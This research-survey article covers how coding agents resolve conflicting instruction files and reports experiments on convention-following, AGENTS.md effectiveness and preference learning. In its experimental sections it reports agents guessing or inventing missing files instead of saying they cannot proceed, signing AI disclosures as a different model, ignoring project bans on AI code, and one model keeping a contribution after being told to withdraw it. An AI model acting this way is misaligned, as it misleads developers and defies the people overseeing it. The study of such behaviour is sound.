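Suppose the developer's personal instructions say "use the logging library" and the project's file says "report progress with print()". The makers of three popular agents each give a different answer about which should take precedence.

- In Copilot, she gets logging. GitHub ranks personal instructions first, those of the repository second and those of the organization last.
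- In Codex, she gets print(). The project's file comes after her personal one, and OpenAI says that later files override earlier ones.
- In Claude Code, she could get either. Anthropic says that when a personal rule and a project rule conflict, Claude may follow either one.

In the June 2026 edition of its page, Anthropic promised that project rules had "higher priority" than personal ones because they loaded later. The later edition describes the same loading order but states that neither set overrides the other. Nothing in the two editions suggests that the mechanism changed. Anthropic seems to have stopped presenting position in the text as a rule of precedence, which makes the newer wording more honest.

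The other two promises depend on the model in the same way. GitHub sends Copilot every relevant set of instructions, whatever its rank, and asks users to avoid conflicts where possible. *Harness Engineering* says of Codex that precedence "holds only by position". In both products, when instructions conflict, the model still receives the lower-ranked one and has to disregard it. Software can enforce precedence only by leaving text out. Codex does this by skipping a folder's AGENTS.md when the folder also contains an AGENTS.override.md, and Claude Code has a setting that excludes chosen files.

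No single order is obviously right. GitHub says personal instructions apply to conversations on its website, and its examples include always answering in Spanish and keeping explanations brief. The preferences of the person reading the answer should prevail on matters like these. OpenAI's order makes more sense for logging preferences in shared code, because the user's colleagues have to maintain the result. Ranking whole files applies the same order to both kinds of preference.

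Agents also differ in how they treat company-wide instructions. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* ranks organization-level instructions last, below AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Claude Code loads a company-wide file first, and individual developers can't exclude it with the setting that excludes other files. Anthropic still tells companies to use settings, which the software enforces, for any rule that must hold.

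The table compares the stated rules for all five places a preference might come from.

| Stated rules | Current request | User file | Project file | Stored memory | Existing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md format | overrides the files | no rule | the closest file wins | no rule | no rule |
| Claude Code | no rule | may win or lose against the project file | may win or lose against the user file | no rule for conflicts | no rule |
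| Codex CLI | comes last, in the user role | yields to the project file | overrides the user file | not to be the only source of required rules | no rule |
| GitHub Copilot | not on the list | first | second, with path-specific files ahead of general ones | not on the list | not on the list |
| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | a user's authority, below a developer's | the authority of the message that carries it | the same, and an agent should follow it even when it arrives through a tool | the authority of the message that carries it | none by default as tool output, with an exception for relevant comments |

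Only the AGENTS.md format explicitly gives the current request priority over the files. The other makers may think this too obvious to write down. The omission still matters in practice because Claude Code puts an emphatic preamble before its instruction files. If a developer asks for a quick export without tests in a project whose file requires them, the model receives two conflicting instructions in the same role, and Anthropic's page gives no rule for choosing between them.

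The last column is nearly empty. Xu and Wu point out that Claude Code's documentation covers conflicts between two instruction files but not between a file and the code. The online shop's conflict over logging is between a file and the code. The *Model Spec* comes closest to resolving such conflicts, because it ranks the file above the code. But that ranking is meant to protect agents from planted text, and OpenAI never claimed that files describe a project more accurately than its code does.

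Users can fill the gap by writing their own rule, but this takes some care. Google's sample GEMINI.md includes instructions to follow the existing coding style in new code and, a few lines later, to indent with two spaces. These conflict in a project that indents with four, and Google doesn't explain on the page which one the agent should follow.

This documentation can't show whether a model follows the instructions it loads. Users can check what was loaded, since Claude Code lists its memory files on request and Codex can log its instruction sources. But Anthropic says it can't guarantee strict compliance, especially when instructions are vague or in conflict. For an action that must happen every time, such as running the tests before a commit, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the software runs regardless of what the model does. A preference about how code should read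 is much harder to turn into a command, so it usually depends on the model's compliance. When Xu and Wu tested Claude Code and Codex on conflicts between the instruction file and the code, both usually followed the file, although Claude Code's documentation had never stated that order of precedence.

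## Experiments on inferring conventions from existing code

A project's instruction file doesn't cover most details, so the agent has to infer those conventions from the code. Human programmers have the same problem. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) read 169 code reviews at Microsoft and found comments about conventions in 38% of them, although the programmers had thought their changes were finished. In 24% of the reviews, a reviewer suggested better names.

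### A statistical model of one project's style

Allamanis and colleagues wrote a program, NATURALIZE, that learned a project's naming and formatting habits from its files. It used an n-gram model, which estimates how likely each word or symbol is from the few before it (four in their tests). Because the model learned from the project's code, it gave a high probability to code that resembled the rest of the project.

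To check a name, NATURALIZE collected other names that appeared in similar surroundings elsewhere in the project. It put each one in place of the original and scored the result:

s(y) = (1/N) · log P(y)

Here y is the piece of code, N is its length in tokens, and P(y) is its probability under the model. In one example, a Microsoft programmer gave a parameter of type QueryResults the vague name "res". The name "i" is much more common in code generally, but it rarely comes after "QueryResults", so it would score badly. A name such as "queryResults", which the programmer's reviewer asked for, would score well.

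NATURALIZE suggested a new name only if its score beat the original's by a set margin. If half of a project's empty methods had a space between the braces and half didn't, it suggested nothing. The researchers tested it on ten Java projects by having it recover names in files it had not learned from. When it made suggestions in half of the places where it could, the original name was among its top suggestions 94% of the time.

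The researchers also sent 18 suggested renamings to five open-source projects, which accepted 14. The developers of JUnit, a testing tool, rejected a change from "e" to "t" because their convention was to use "e". NATURALIZE had suggested "t" because other parts of JUnit used it, but those parts didn't follow the developers' convention. The developers changed them after the researchers pointed this out.

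### Imitating the files an agent has opened

Given the CSV request, a coding agent would probably open the shop's two existing exports and write a third that looks like them, because language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. The agent therefore usually relies on a few files, whereas NATURALIZE built a model from all of the project's files. The agent also has to write something even when the files it read disagree.

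In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents imitate existing code. They built a small web application for managing tasks and projects. Tasks and projects each had three endpoints (functions that answer a particular kind of web request), for creating, updating and listing them, and each endpoint had its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task. The request left one choice open, such as whether to send the task's ID as a number or as text, and the hidden tests accepted both versions. The researchers studied six such choices with four agents: two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex CLI.

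When the researchers removed the existing endpoints, leaving nothing to copy, the four agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing endpoints did the opposite, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs. The request included an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions, without specifying them.

The researchers then mixed two conventions across the existing files. In the table, B is one convention, and every file not listed uses the other.

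| Existing files that use B | New endpoints that use B |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| one task file | 21% |
| two task files | 49% |
| all three task files | 96% |
| all three project files | 4% |
| all six | over 99% |

Three of the six files use B in both the fourth and fifth rows, but the results are almost opposite. The ten-module calculation counted every module equally, whereas these agents gave nearly all the weight to code about tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the project files in its context in all 45 runs where those files sent IDs as text, and it discussed the difference in 22 of them, so it hadn't simply missed the files. Favoring the task files is often sensible, since developers whose programs read tasks from several endpoints will want the task IDs in the same form.

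Which task files used B also mattered. gpt-6-sol used text IDs in none of 15 runs when the files for creating and updating tasks had them, but in all 15 when the files for updating and listing tasks did. When Sonnet had to choose how to write field names, it followed one example in the listing file in 11 of 15 runs, but never followed two examples in the other files. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no clear effect. The listing file may have had so much influence because listing tasks is the existing job most like fetching one task, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

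The researchers repeated part of the experiment in four open-source repositories, written in Python, Go and TypeScript. The agents matched the nearby code's error handling in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify. They matched its choice of whether to wrap each response in an outer field named "data" in 85%. All 207 solutions matched when the nearby code had no wrapper, which is how the agents write responses by default, but only 148 of 210 matched when it had one. In the Go repository, Sonnet never added the wrapper in 30 attempts. A test of convention matching will therefore overstate how well an agent follows conventions if the project's conventions happen to be the model's defaults.

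### Which facts the agent needs when it writes

An agent can also know a project's conventions without having read its files, if the model learned them in training. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, separate these two sources. They define an edit's "coherence debt" as the number of facts it needs that neither source supplies:

D = |C \ (R ∪ K)|

C is the set of facts the edit depends on, R is the set of facts in the model's recent input, and K is the set of facts the model learned in training.

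To make K nearly empty, they invented four programming libraries and asked models to update code from version 1 to version 2. Each update had 12 requirements. Without the files or the rules, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 trials, which shows that they couldn't guess even one of the rules. When the prompt included both, the models met at least nine requirements in 299 of 300 trials.

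In another experiment, agents worked on eight groups of files, each built around a random value stored in one place. Four tests depended on each value. As the researchers removed more of the values, the number of tests passed in the median trial fell in a straight line:

| Values removed | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

When a fact was missing, all the work that depended on it failed, and no other work did. A fact's position in the input made no visible difference, even when 128,000 characters separated it from the edit. Nearly every run with the fact present succeeded, so a small effect of distance could have gone unnoticed. The software also never dropped anything from the input in these runs, as it can when it summarizes a long session.

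When facts were missing, agents usually guessed. When all eight values were missing, Claude Opus reported in all eight of its trials that it couldn't proceed, but Sonnet did so in only two of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did. Claude Haiku invented the missing file in three of eight trials. A developer therefore can't assume from a tidy new export that the agent looked at the old ones.

Agents didn't always follow the existing code they were given. In another test, Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents code that followed good practice, such as handling sums of money without rounding errors, but no written standard. The agents followed that practice in only 33% of decisions, compared with 100% when they also had a written standard that agreed with the code. Zhu and colleagues' agents followed existing code far more reliably, perhaps because the request included an instruction to follow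 existing conventions, or because the examples were so similar to the new endpoint. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

Mohammadi and colleagues also looked at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of problems from popular open-source projects. On these tasks, their measure of how much relevant code an agent had read predicted success no better than chance. They suggest that the models may already know these projects from training, though the measure may also have missed the connections that mattered. If the models do know the projects, researchers who test on famous repositories may count remembered conventions as inferred ones.

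### Conventions that rarely show in any one file

The form of an ID is visible in every endpoint that returns one, but other conventions appear in only one place, or in a file that the agent has no reason to open. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one, an agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. The agent wrote tests, updated the documentation inside the code, and passed all 171 of the researchers' tests, but it didn't add an entry to the project's changelog, which the contributor guide requires.

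The second example is Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. When encoding fails on a certain kind of malformed text, its main encoding function repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to encode text in chunks. It kept the repair in the old path, as requested, but left it out of the new one. The patch still passed all 18 tests. The agent could see the convention in the existing code but didn't recognize that it also applied to the new code.

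He and colleagues checked patches for 121 tasks in six Python projects. They separated conventions about how the program behaves from conventions about what a contribution should include, such as tests, documentation, a changelog entry and the right style. They also tried giving agents a prepared package of the project's conventions.

| Model | Behavior conventions met | Contribution conventions met | Contribution conventions met, with package | Tasks with every test and convention met, without and with package |
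|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 34% | 49% | 4 and 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95% | 32% | 43% | 3 and 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88% | 25% | 33% | 1 and 2 |

Without the package, no model produced more than four fully acceptable patches out of 121. These are lighter models, and stronger ones might do better. The package clearly improved the contribution figures, but the gains in fully acceptable patches were too small to be statistically significant. General documentation of how the code worked barely changed the contribution figures.

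RepoNorm, the program that prepares the package, looks for exceptions to a convention instead of just copying the nearest file. In Jinja, it might find that two filters return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. A model then proposes that every filter that turns a list into a single value does this. RepoNorm checks the relevant functions and finds that the filter that adds up a list returns zero and the one that joins text returns empty text, so it narrows the rule to filters that pick out one item, such as the first or the largest. It also checks whether matching examples share code. Jinja's filters for the smallest and largest item use the same helper function, so RepoNorm doesn't count them as independent evidence. The ten-module calculation showed how much this precaution can matter.

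Accepting candidates cautiously limited how many conventions the packages covered. In a sample of 300 entries, 86% were entirely correct, but the packages fully covered only 35 of the 160 conventions that the tasks called for. When a model reviewed the uncertain candidates and accepted more of them, coverage rose to 84 conventions and accuracy fell to 75%. Agents with the standard package also used about a third more tokens while coding.

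Structure is harder to copy than style. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) uses 21 small C++ tasks to test whether agents keep a project easy to maintain. Of 483 results, 64 behaved correctly but had the wrong structure. The pass rate was only 4.3% on changes that had to follow the project's rules about which parts may depend on which. *PAGENT* (2025) describes agents writing new functions where the project already had a suitable helper. Its examples come from older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so they may exaggerate the problem today.

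Some rules appear nowhere in the repository. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that match the local style and pass the tests, but break a rule known only to people in the field. For example, the shop's accountant may need cancelled orders to stay in every export. If neither existing export has ever included a case with a cancelled order, reading them more carefully won't reveal the rule. Developers sometimes mention such rules when they discuss changes. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) collects design rules from these discussions and scores patches against them separately from the tests.

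Reviewers of agents' work see the same gap. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of changes that agents proposed on GitHub, concludes that much of the revision was due to a poor fit with the team's expectations rather than broken code. It recommends putting the project's style and rules in the agent's instructions. It is less clear how much a good fit makes reviewers more likely to accept a change. *AIDev* (2026) lists the effect of following conventions on review effort and acceptance as a question for future research.

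### Inherited code

An agent that imitates nearby code also imitates decisions that nobody on the current team made. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents with nothing to copy used a lookup table to turn a task's priority number into a label in 59 of 60 runs. When every existing endpoint used a chain of "if" statements, none of 60 runs used the table. The agents copied the chain without knowing whether it had met some old requirement or a former maintainer had just liked writing it that way.

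A project that is halfway through changing a convention gives agents conflicting examples. The table of task and project files can be read as describing such a project, with B as the new convention. After the team has converted one task file, 21% of new endpoints use the new form. After two, 49% do, so about half of the agents' new endpoints will also need converting. The order of conversion matters too. In Sonnet's runs on field names, a team that converted the listing file first would have got the new form in 11 of 15 new endpoints, while a team that started with the other two files would have got it in none.

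The experiment didn't vary the age of the files, so it can't show whether agents would prefer the newer form if they could tell which form was newer. Stating the preferred form as a rule in the instruction file did work. In the four open-source repositories, it raised the number of working solutions that used the wrapper from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120, even though none of the nearby code used it.

An agent may also have written the earlier code, as in the ten-module example. If a developer has an agent start a project from scratch, the first files will probably reflect the habits that all four agents shared, even though their models came from two companies. The next agent will follow those files, and after a few months the project will have a firm convention that no person chose.

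Copying is more dangerous when the old code has a bug or a security hole. Both versions of every choice in Zhu and colleagues' experiment worked, so imitation did no harm there. Their results don't show whether an agent would recognize a faulty pattern and refuse to repeat it. Copying too little can also cause a defect, as in the Tiktoken patch, where the new code needed a safeguard that the old code contained.

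Allamanis and colleagues tested how NATURALIZE handled bad examples by replacing more and more of the variable names in their ten projects with meaningless ones. The program suggested meaningless names less often than they appeared in the damaged code, because a name that appears everywhere does little to help predict what should come next. This protection depends on the bad names being scattered. A faulty pattern that programmers have copied consistently for years is as regular as a good one, so nothing would lead a statistical model to avoid it.

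Version history could help tell the two apart. RepoNorm searches past commits to answer specific questions about a proposed convention, such as whether the team deliberately kept a behavior when it moved the code. A relevant commit can support or qualify a rule, but RepoNorm never accepts or rejects a rule based on history alone. He and colleagues didn't measure how much the history contributed to their results.

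Automatic style checks are another possible safeguard. Allamanis and colleagues used NATURALIZE to generate settings for a code formatter and to reject commits that looked out of place. With 5% of good code wrongly rejected, it caught 40% of the samples in which they had changed a name or some spacing. But a check like this enforces whatever the project does most often, so in the half-converted project it would tend to reject the new convention until most of the files had changed.

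## Experiments on whether instruction files help

A team that doesn't want agents to guess its conventions can write them in an instruction file. Such a file can change the code, as Zhu and colleagues' rule about response wrappers did. It is harder to establish whether the file improves the work overall, even when it is correct and nothing contradicts it. Most researchers have measured this by running hidden tests, which the agent never sees, on its finished code.

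### Success with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already written instruction files. The researchers collected these tasks themselves because the established benchmarks included no such projects. Each task was a bug fix or new feature that the developers had already completed. Models wrote the task descriptions and new tests, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each agent tried each task once without an instruction file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command.

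| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

Each cell gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task. The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4 points, or about three tasks in 138, and the generated files lowered it by about two points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference of about four points between the two kinds of file was. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from popular projects, generated files changed the average success rate by only half a point. Costs rose more consistently, with generated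 files adding 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and the developers' files adding about 19%.

Developers' files may still be useful despite these results. If the 2.4-point gain were real, each additional task solved would cost a team about $3.50 in extra model use, which would be good value.

The files changed how the agents worked. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. So the success rates didn't stay flat simply because agents ignored the files.

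Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested whether it matters how the text reaches the agent. Claude Code received 15 tasks and Codex 17, from three Python projects, and each agent attempted each task three times under each of three conditions. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 runs without the instruction file, 25 with its full text always in the input, and 25 when it could open notes on particular topics as needed. Codex passed 30, 29 and 27 of 51 runs under the same conditions. In two of the projects, the notes were roughly 10 and 18 times as long as the instruction file, so the agents had access to more information as well as a different way of getting it, but they still did no better.

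The experiment was too small to detect moderate effects. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true gain of 30 points. The near misses he inspected, where the code failed one to four hidden tests, may be more informative. In one, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly, which an instruction file would not have prevented.

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did report a large gain. The study took rules from 679 instruction files on GitHub and tested them on Claude Code with Opus 4.6. It used 58 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the agent had solved in one or two of three trial runs, so rules could either raise or lower its success rate. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either the researchers' carefully chosen rules or three instruction files picked at random.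 It solved 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of programming, such as advice on web interfaces for Python tasks.

All seven sets of rules scored above the 50.0% baseline, which the researchers treat as evidence that rules help. But all seven comparisons use the same baseline, which came from a single run of each task. In their next experiment, the same tasks without rules averaged 60.3% over three runs. Two of the seven sets scored above that figure, one tied with it and four scored below it. Much of the apparent gain from random rules is therefore probably due to a baseline that was low by chance.

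A file can also affect one agent strongly and barely affect others. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a rules file lowered Codex CLI's score on hidden tests by a third, while the scores of three other agents changed by less than 2.5 points.

### Time and cost

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that instruction files reduced an agent's running time and output, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found that they added expense. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The researchers checked that 50 of the results were real attempts but didn't test whether the code was correct, so the faster runs may have produced worse code.

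Differences in the tasks and files seem more likely to explain why the studies disagree than the difference in agents that Khatri suggests. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model, and its average cost still rose from $0.38 to $0.54 with the developers' files. Lulla and colleagues only used changes of at most 100 lines, and only projects whose file covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They also measured time and tokens instead of dollars, and the median number of input tokens rose slightly.

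They speculate that the instruction file saves time because the agent explores less. Gloaguen and colleagues measured exploration by counting the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that needed changing, and found that instruction files did not meaningfully reduce it. In Khatri's runs, Codex averaged 32 tool calls in all three conditions.

An instruction file can make an agent slower or faster, depending on what it contains. One of Khatri's projects, a compiler called opshin, has an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt with the warning and 3.7 times without it, and the average attempt took 34 minutes instead of 45. Khatri noticed this only after the fact, on five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. The mechanism is still easy to believe, because an agent can't learn that tests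 are slow by reading them and has to run them.

### What hidden tests leave out

Suppose the online shop's AGENTS.md has a correct instruction to use the logging library. An agent with the file writes an export that logs its progress with the library, while an agent without the file writes one that calls print(). Both exports produce the same CSV and pass the same tests, but the developer wanted only the one that uses the library.

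Gloaguen and colleagues designed their tests so that choices like this would not affect the results. They edited the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks by hand so that any working solution could pass, for example by no longer requiring the exact wording of an error message. This is a fair way to measure correctness, but it gives agents no credit for many of the things people write instruction files to get.

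Counting solved tasks can be a misleading way to judge a rule. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 18 rules, removed them one at a time, and counted how many tasks it then solved. The agent solved more tasks without the rule to follow the project's existing code style, so they listed that rule as harmful. The difference could easily have been chance. Even if it was real, they did not check whether the code matched the project's style, which was the rule's only purpose.

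The experiments also don't measure whether the agent follows the process a user wants. A developer may want the agent to find the cause of a bug before editing anything, or to explain the change afterwards. *SWE-Together* (2026) tests agents on tasks from recorded user sessions, and scores the reference solutions against what the users wanted. About 35% of the goals that those solutions failed to meet were about process, and no final patch could have met them.

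Instruction files have far larger effects when researchers measure whether agents follow the conventions in them. In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, for example, agents followed good practice much more often once they also had a written standard. The two sets of findings are compatible because the files have little effect on whether the code works, at least with capable models and ordinary tasks, but a large effect on whether it is written as requested.

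### Length, position and layout

Agents don't always follow an instruction file. McMillan (2026) measured how often they do in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* by using an instruction to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", which no agent would do by accident. Without a file, Claude Code wrote the comment in none of 524 functions. With the instruction at the top of a 250-line CLAUDE.md, it wrote the comment in 67.7% of functions.

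McMillan then varied the file over many sessions on a TypeScript project, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Position: top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Layout: one file, two files, or two files plus more in subfolders | 68%, 68%, 62% |
| A contradictory rule in the second file: absent or present | 64%, 64% |

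None of these differences was statistically significant. A further analysis favored "no effect" by roughly ten to one for length and twenty to one for contradiction. For position and layout, effects smaller than about six points remain possible. Within the range tested, length and position don't seem to matter much, although developers often hear that they should keep these files short and put important rules first. The results might differ for a file of several thousand lines.

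Compliance depended far more on the task than on the instruction file. The agent added the comment to 71% of functions when it built an analytics page, but to only 45% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each function the agent wrote. At a steady rate, compliance of 70% would fall to about 57% ten functions later. In practice the decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. In sessions with any omissions, the first typically came early, at the fourth function. McMillan had not set out to test for the decline and found it while analysing the data.

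The instruction to add the comment is unusual because nothing else in the project supports it. A rule to use the logging library, for example, would get some support from modules that already use it. The 68% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a general compliance rate. McMillan also found no detectable link between how often an agent added the comment and how many of the task's tests passed, after adjusting for differences between tasks. A team that relied on its tests would not notice that about a third of the comments were missing.

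### A loaded file and one merely present

McMillan's agents received their file automatically, but many projects keep rules elsewhere, such as in a contributor guide or a separate policy, and assume that contributors will look for them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested that assumption with 106 real issues from 49 projects with written rules about AI-generated code. For each issue, an agent had to fix the problem and write a description to accompany its contribution.

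Without being prompted, the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never opened that file. The agent described earlier that left out Jinja's changelog entry broke a rule in a contributor guide of this kind.

The researchers then tried adding a line to AGENTS.md, which the agents did load. One version only reminded the agent that the project had an AI policy, and another quoted the rule.

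| Runs that complied | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed AI use, no prompt | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclosed AI use, reminder | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| Disclosed AI use, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Ran a required check, no prompt | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Ran a required check, rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Declined where the project bans AI code, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

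Each figure comes from 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. Quoting the disclosure rule clearly helped three of the four agents. The reminder alone didn't help Sonnet, which still needed the full text. A line such as "see CONTRIBUTING.md for our conventions" may therefore be a poor substitute for the conventions themselves.

Agents didn't always follow a rule they had loaded. Quoting the requirement to run checks had almost no effect, which is hard to reconcile with Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents run more tests when they have an instruction file. Correcting the agent afterwards worked much better. When the researchers examined the finished contribution and sent the agent one message naming the clause it had broken, every agent reached at least 90% on the checks. Even this kind of message didn't reliably enforce bans, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution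 in all 30 runs in which the researchers told it to withdraw.

Some of the disclosures were also false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude's.

### Content that earned its cost

Instruction files often describe the project's structure, but this seems to help little. Eight of the 12 developer-written files in Gloaguen and colleagues' study included such a description, yet agents still took about as long to find the right files. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the instruction file it had already been given. The descriptions probably add little because they repeat what the README and other documents already cover. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, generated instruction files raised the success rate by an average of 2.7 points across the three agents tested and did better than the developer-written ones. A generated overview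 may be worth having in a project with no documentation.

There is even less evidence that general advice about good programming helps. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, rules from the wrong field did about as well as rules from the right one, so their content can't have mattered much. They argue that prohibitions are the exception. When they removed "do not refactor unrelated code" from their 18 rules, the agent solved seven fewer of 35 tasks. Two other prohibitions also seemed to help. The four rules that seemed to hurt were all instructions to do something.

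That pattern is suggestive at best. Only the refactoring result was significant by itself, and it would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested. The rule against installing new dependencies seemed to help as part of the set, but when it was the only rule, the agent failed four of 17 tasks that it had previously solved, compared with about two expected by chance. Still, a ban on unrelated refactoring is sensible to include, since few developers want to review changes they didn't request.

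Zhang and colleagues excluded project-specific rules, which made up 65% of the rules they had collected. The best evidence that instruction files help concerns rules of this kind: which package tool to use, how slow the tests are, what form a response should take, and whether to disclose the use of AI. An agent either can't learn these things from the code or would choose differently by default.

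Loading such lines costs little. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and the cost of a task, so the expense seems to come mostly from what the agent does in response. Removing the testing instructions from generated files cut GPT-5.2's cost from $0.47 to $0.37 per task on the new benchmark, with little change in success. The shop's line about running the tests before committing will also add some cost to every task, which the developer may gladly accept. The line "Use the logging library" adds almost no cost and, as long as the shop still uses that library, saves her from having to correct a mistake that hidden tests would not catch.

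## Experiments on learning preferences from past edits, choices and conversations

An instruction file contains only what somebody thought to write down, but people also show their preferences when they edit an agent's work or choose among its options. The shop's developer might replace print() with a logging call in every draft, or a traveller might repeatedly pick the cheap option. Software needs six steps to learn from such events, and any of them can fail: recording the events, proposing a preference that would explain them, checking the proposal against other evidence, storing the preference with its scope, finding it when it is relevant, and applying it.

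### Explaining an edit in words

People often edit a writing assistant's draft before they use it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, an early program that learns users' preferences from these edits. CIPHER gives the draft and the edited version to a language model and asks for a short description of the preference that best explains the changes, such as "bullet points". It stores the description with an embedding of the text the user was working on. For the next request, it finds the most similar earlier texts, merges their descriptions into one, and adds the result to the assistant's prompt. The user can read and correct the description.

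Gao and colleagues measured the user's effort by edit distance, the minimum number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the final version. If each word is one token, changing "Dear Dr Lee" to "Hi Lee" takes one replacement and one deletion, so the distance is two. The aim is to minimize the total distance over all drafts.

In the test, GPT-4 simulated a user who edited 200 summaries and 200 emails. The user's preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, the user wanted news articles retold as stories for young children and Wikipedia pages cut down to bullet points. The assistant was not told which kind of document it had.

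| What the assistant used | Tokens edited, summaries | Tokens edited, emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the past | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| The five most similar past edits, without descriptions | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER, with descriptions from the five most similar texts | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

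Using a single preference description for every kind of document made the summaries worse than learning nothing. Using raw edits helped with summaries but not with emails, so putting the preference into words was useful in itself. The user still had to edit CIPHER's output about five times as much as output based on the true preferences. CIPHER's description was closest to the right preference for 48% of summaries and 47% of emails, compared with 20% and 25% for guessing. One early description for Wikipedia pages included both bullet points and a question-and-answer style, but the user wanted the question-and-answer style only for film reviews.

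CIPHER also treats every edit as the result of a preference. People edit for other reasons, such as to correct a wrong date or column name, and CIPHER may store those corrections as preferences.

Even so, an edit is unusually good evidence because it shows both what the user chose and what she rejected, while her finished documents show only the final version. An agent that finds short paragraphs in ten of her old reports can infer a convention, much as it would from ten code modules, but it can't tell whether they were her choice or came from a template, an editor or a co-author. Reports to her manager are also weak evidence of how she would write to a friend. In the email test, the preferences for those two readers were nearly opposite.

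### One preference, from events to memory

Yoon and colleagues, whose travel examples appeared earlier, built 4,695 test cases from 459 interaction histories averaging 15 sessions each. Their method, PREFINE, keeps one short statement about the user and revises it after every session. A language model proposes a statement and then, under different instructions, checks it against the whole record so far. It checks whether the record supports the statement and whether the statement does more than repeat a single choice, could guide later decisions, and is consistent over time. If the statement fails, the model can revise it up to five times.

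One of their examples runs through four sessions:

| Session | What the software recorded | Proposals that failed the check | Statement that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a search for films with an average rating of 6 | prefers moderately rated films; prefers accessible films | accepts modest options over top-tier ones |
| 2 | a weather query for San Francisco | prefers films but uses other services | puts films first but uses other services |
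| 3 | a compact rental car and a cheap restaurant | none | prefers economical, simple options of all kinds |
| 4 | a one-star hotel | none | prefers budget-friendly, simple interactions |

The stored memory describes a budget-conscious user with a simple style of interaction. When the user asks for a flight, the agent fills in economy class, although no earlier session involved a flight.

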